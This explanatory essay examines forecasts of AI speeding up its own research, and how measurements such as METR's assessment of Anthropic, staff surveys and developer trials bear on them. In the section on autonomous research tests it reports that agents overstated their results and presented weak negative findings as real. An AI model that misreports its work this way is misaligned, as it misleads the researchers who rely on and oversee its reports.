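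AI could also learn more efficiently than people do. For its size, a brain gets far less data in a lifetime than developers give a language model, and even an AI researcher spends most of that lifetime on something other than AI research. Allowing for better data and learning methods as well, Davidson and Houlden put the limit on efficiency 6 to 16 factors of ten away, though they admit this is largely guesswork.

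In the simulation, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress stops accelerating. With the limit ten orders of magnitude away, that point comes after a roughly 50-fold improvement. If *r* starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for almost three quarters of the distance.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of ordinary progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. But much of that progress comes from the initial jump in speed rather than from later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, and they assume this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Because software accounts for half of all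 progress in their model, a constant eightfold speed-up would produce four years of progress in one year. So you can accept their 60% figure and still think that progress won't keep accelerating.

### Training the next model

The formula for doubling times assumes that AI researchers benefit from each discovery immediately. This is roughly true when the discovery is a faster way to run an existing model. Other discoveries help only after a developer trains a new model, which can take months. If every generation takes three months to train, infinitely many doublings can't fit into 20 months. Each generation could still bring a larger gain than the last, because more capable AI would have done the research for it.

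Developers could also shorten their training runs. If algorithms become eight times as efficient, a developer who used to train for three months can train for the same time and get eight times the effective compute, or train for about three weeks and get twice the original amount. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held when they let developers use some of their progress to shorten training. Over a year, progress could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but almost certainly not thirty.

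In a small test case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining will now start in January at the earliest, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

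The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A six-week delay in getting a new model can set progress back by only a few days because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, and the new model can use whatever they find. The company loses only the new model's help for those six weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late would then set progress back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If it would make research 50% faster, the setback would be three weeks. Stopping all research would set progress back by the full six weeks.

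A shorter delay can matter more if it applies to every model. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If it continued this throughout takeoff, Lifland expects the two milestones would be delayed by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

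Amodei said he wanted to make the next model safer, and six weeks of security work may well do that. But delaying one training run does very little to slow AI progress.

### Chips and factories

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that differ in how quickly they work and what eventually stops them.

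| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs, which take weeks or months | The most efficient learning possible |
| Chip technology | Manufacturing a new design and replacing old chips, which takes a year or more | The least energy a calculation can use |
| Chip production | Building factories and power supplies, which takes years | The energy and materials people can obtain |

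The software loop is the fastest, since a developer can copy a better program onto chips it already owns. But if software reaches its limit, or if *r* is too low, the other two loops could still produce an explosion. Davidson and colleagues think this explosion would start more gradually but might eventually become very fast. They estimate that feedback could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, well beyond Davidson and Houlden's range for software.

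The loops can also accelerate progress together even if none could alone. If *r* is 0.8, each software doubling takes 19% longer than the last in the simple model. Suppose each doubling also brings in enough money, or improves chip design enough, to increase computing power by 19%. The extra hardware runs 19% more AI researchers, so each doubling takes the same time as the last. Any larger increase in computing power makes each doubling faster than the last.

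Which loop dominates would also affect who gains power. A software explosion could happen inside one company before anyone else had time to respond. An explosion that needed new chips and factories would involve many companies and countries, so power would probably be more spread out.

### From days to decades

Some of the fastest forecasts predate large language models. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue that an intelligence explosion could last years, months, days or even seconds. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a transition of days or weeks plausible. The shortest times in both forecasts now look too short, because training a new model takes weeks or months and experiments also take time. They would be more plausible if AI could improve itself greatly without retraining.

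*AI 2027* allows about eight months between AI that automates coding and a superintelligent AI researcher. It estimates how long people would take to make that progress on their own, then divides by how much AI would speed them up. Davidson and Houlden calculate that this fits about six years of ordinary progress into eight months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than that. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argues that once AI starts improving itself, calculations about what it can't do will stop mattering.

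In an earlier model (2023), Davidson forecast about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs and AI that could do all of them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten (2023) objected that technologies often improve quickly and then stop. Aircraft went from 56 km/h to more than three times the speed of sound in about 60 years, but have hardly got faster since, even though engineers went from slide rules to supercomputers. Better research tools didn't help because physics and cost limited aircraft speed. The reader conceded that nobody knows of a similar limit for intelligence. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on about as much power as a light bulb, but not how far intelligence can go beyond that level.

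Davidson and Houlden expect a software explosion to continue through at least several tenfold improvements, while Epoch AI's argument about compute bottlenecks implies that it would fade before the first. A developer could settle much of this disagreement by automating its research while keeping its chips fixed, but no company has a commercial reason to do so.

The slowest forecasts are mostly about society rather than AI laboratories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They could be right even if AI research speeds up dramatically. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is narrow, in work where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics.

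Politics could also slow progress, particularly if developers need more chips. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These obstacles make a fast hardware explosion much less likely, but they do little to stop a company from improving software on chips it already has.

### Why earlier dates don't imply runaway growth

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic moved Davidson strongly towards shorter timelines, but it made him only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once AI had automated the research. The date of automation depends on how good AI already is at research and how fast it's improving, whereas continued acceleration depends on what happens after automation, which nobody has observed.

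Davidson breaks the feedback into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. The report persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in AI capability had added a lot of labour.

Davidson changed his mind less about how far labour can increase total effort. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without a matching increase in compute growth, which rules out the most severe kind of compute bottleneck. But a milder bottleneck, which he always thought was more plausible, could still appear once labour has grown much more.

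He has also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress research effort produces, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate more, because something else must then have made research more productive.

Even with good measurements of the current pace, it is hard to tell whether *r* is above or below 1. With *p* at 0.3, an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last, and an *r* of 0.8 makes it about 5% longer. If one doubling takes three months, the next would take only about eight days longer with the lower *r* than with the higher one, and nobody can date a doubling of software efficiency that precisely. After ten doublings, the next would take about two months with the higher *r* and five with the lower, but by then software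 would be about a thousand times as efficient.

Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether faster research will keep speeding up. If it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast anyway, and he doubts the world could handle even that pace.

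## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Davidson forecasts a two- to threefold speed-up once AI does all the research. AI already does some of it, and several groups have tried to measure the effect. Their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because some groups measure how fast people write code, others how fast they get research done, and others how fast the resulting models improve.

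Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four of coding, three of waiting for experiments, and three of reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so the team finishes 1.56 times as many projects a year. If better algorithms normally account for half the growth in effective compute and bigger training runs account for the rest, overall progress becomes 0.5 × 1.56 + 0.5 = 1.28 times as fast. This is why Cotra thinks AI would have to multiply research labour perhaps tenfold to double overall progress.

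### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment measures how fast Anthropic's models improve. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to review its internal data, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves.

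The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

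*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the newer unreleased models don't fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, though the public models alone could. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier reports, to about 1.9.

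A one-time jump worth one year of progress leaves a company permanently one year ahead of its old trend, while doubling the pace puts it one year ahead after one year and five years ahead after five. METR now considers a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump. It saw no clear sign in the index that the pace is still rising, but it said some evidence that Anthropic redacted makes this more plausible.

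### Other explanations for the 1.9

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lewis raised a similar problem with all such indexes, whose points aren't equal steps in ability. This problem gets worse as models approach full marks on more of the tests, which is happening with Anthropic's benchmarks.

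The estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.9 could still be the better estimate of Anthropic's own pace.

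Another possible problem is that METR's comparison period was one in which Anthropic's progress was relatively slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than in those months, the speed-up is about 1.5 rather than 1.9.

The arrival of reasoning models could also explain part of the change. Epoch AI found that these models improve two to three times as fast as others. Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, 11 months into the 19-month comparison period. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled then and stayed constant, its average pace over the comparison period would be 1.42 times the original. The later pace, at twice the original, would look about 1.4 times as fast as that average even if nothing changed in October 2025. The true effect is probably smaller, because reasoning models also brought a one-time jump in scores, which made the earlier period look faster.

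These explanations leave a real acceleration likely, but the public data can't tell a speed-up of 1.3 from one of 2.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That implies Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI had not become more helpful. METR is much less sure of this share than of the acceleration itself, and it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

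METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that compute for agents, experiments and search could still have contributed. Similarly, OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown significantly.

Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause either. One thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress. Another told METR that people used to skip many experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that Mythos Preview had made implementation almost effortless. A third said colleagues had found promising directions by giving an internal agent system ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked.

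Faster coding can therefore help more than the ten-week example suggests, because it lets researchers get results from ideas they would otherwise never have tested, as well as do the same work faster. Imagine an idea that has a 5% chance of working and would be worth 20 days of research if it did. On average it is worth one day, so it is worth trying if implementation takes an hour but not if it takes two days.

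People still run this process. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

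This affects some of METR's conclusions much more than others. Outsiders can see the index scores and argue about the 1.9, but they can't check why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI or why it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the absence of an obvious bottleneck significant. Both conclusions matter most for predicting whether progress will keep speeding up. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter, however, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

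METR has some independence. It relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also kept control of its conclusions. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

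The public version of a report can leave out a lot, as an earlier disclosure from Anthropic shows. The version published in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

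Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Cotra thinks it already has. However, the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared it with a fairly slow period. A speed-up of 1.9 on METR's measure could therefore be smaller on Anthropic's.

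### Code, research and staff estimates

Anthropic's own figures are much larger than 1.9, but few of them measure research and none measures the growth of capabilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the earlier figures for code. The later ones come from the company's October 2026 securities filing, as Infobae reported. The filing also gives Claude's share of code contributions in September as over 90%.

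| Figure | Earlier value | Later value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times the level before coding agents (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times the 2024 level (third quarter of 2026) | Amount of code |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52-fold (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Coding towards a fixed goal |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Who leads the work |
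| Staff estimates of uplift | 4 (March 2026) | 12 (October 2026) | How productive people feel |

The amount of code is the weakest of these measures of research speed. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, but neither Anthropic nor METR claims that research became twelve times as fast in those four months. Some of the extra work went into handling the extra code. The changes overwhelmed the company's system for storing and merging them, so Claude helped a team of seven build a new one.

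Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how eight times as much code affects research output. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. In a Cobb–Douglas function, for example, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is the weight on code, which gives 2 if *s* is a third and 2.8 if it is a half. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. Anthropic says that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and The Decoder reports the company's view that Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025.

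Claude's 26% share of research and development comes closer to measuring research. Anthropic estimated the share using ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. If Claude did its part without taking any human time, people would have 74% of the work left and could finish 1.35 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with the other 74%, but it shows that Claude's share can grow rapidly while the speed-up is still modest.

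The staff estimates are harder to interpret. The median of 4 comes from a survey of 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that for a literal factor of 4, AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, including for meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. An employee who answers "4" may mean only that coding feels four times as fast.

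The figure of 12 is the average from informal Slack polls in which company staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. It is close to the tenfold uplift that Cotra derived from overall progress, but both numbers are rough, so the agreement could easily be chance.

METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, included in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because it had a small sample, poor framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

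The results of even careful surveys depend on the question asked. METR (2026) asked people both how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value. If AI lets you make a chart in one hour instead of ten, you work ten times as fast. But if the chart was worth only two hours of your time, the gain in value is twofold.

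### Controlled trials of developers

Participants in that survey recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. A controlled trial that METR ran around that time gave a very different result. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI mostly on the tasks it suits.

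METR (2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had done so by 20%.

The developers believed that tasks took 20% less time, a speed-up of 1.25, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their figures of 4 and 12 would fall to 2.7 and 8. The error might not be exactly the same at another company with much better AI, but an error of this size wouldn't turn a large speed-up into a slowdown.

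The trial also tested an unusually difficult case for AI, because people who have worked on a project for years already know it well and have less to gain from help than newcomers. In a related study, METR had an AI agent do some of the tasks by itself. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Counting only passed tests would have missed most of the remaining work.

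METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took about 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant.

These results probably underestimate the speedup, because AI had become useful enough to affect who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

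If AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 25% across all tasks. But a trial would show no saving if the developer submitted only the tasks on which AI made no difference. Developers who had several agents working at once also found it hard to say how long any single task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but that its data were weak evidence of how much, and it decided to change the trial's design.

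The trials measure coding with older models, so they can't refute a claim about Anthropic's research in October 2026. They are better evidence of how well people judge their own speed. A company could measure how much AI helps by assigning access at random, but few would accept the lost output if AI is as useful as claimed.

### When agents do the research alone

In other tests, models do the research without people. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes one in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

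Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. In a real laboratory, someone would have to repeat the experiments before relying on them, which would be expensive. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, however, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate budget for chips, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

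The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that the agents had made up or picked by hand. They presented these weak negative results as real findings. They also abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000.

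Better feedback might not have helped. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the software around the first model probably didn't cause them.

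Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these problems because anonymous conference review is unreliable too. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

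These failures are compatible with a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because its researchers choose the questions, notice when an approach isn't working and decide which results to trust, while AI does more and more of the work in between. The agents in both tests were good at that work but poor at the tasks Anthropic's researchers do themselves, which fits METR's finding that none of the AI evaluations that models designed was useful.

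But they do limit how much AI can speed up research unless its judgement improves. Even instant coding would leave six weeks of the ten-week project. It helps to run experiments faster and to try unlikely ideas with less effort, but someone still has to decide what to test. Epoch AI has proposed a way to track whether AI is taking over those decisions. The method divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings every few months could show AI getting better at choosing research directions long before the change appeared in an index of capabilities.
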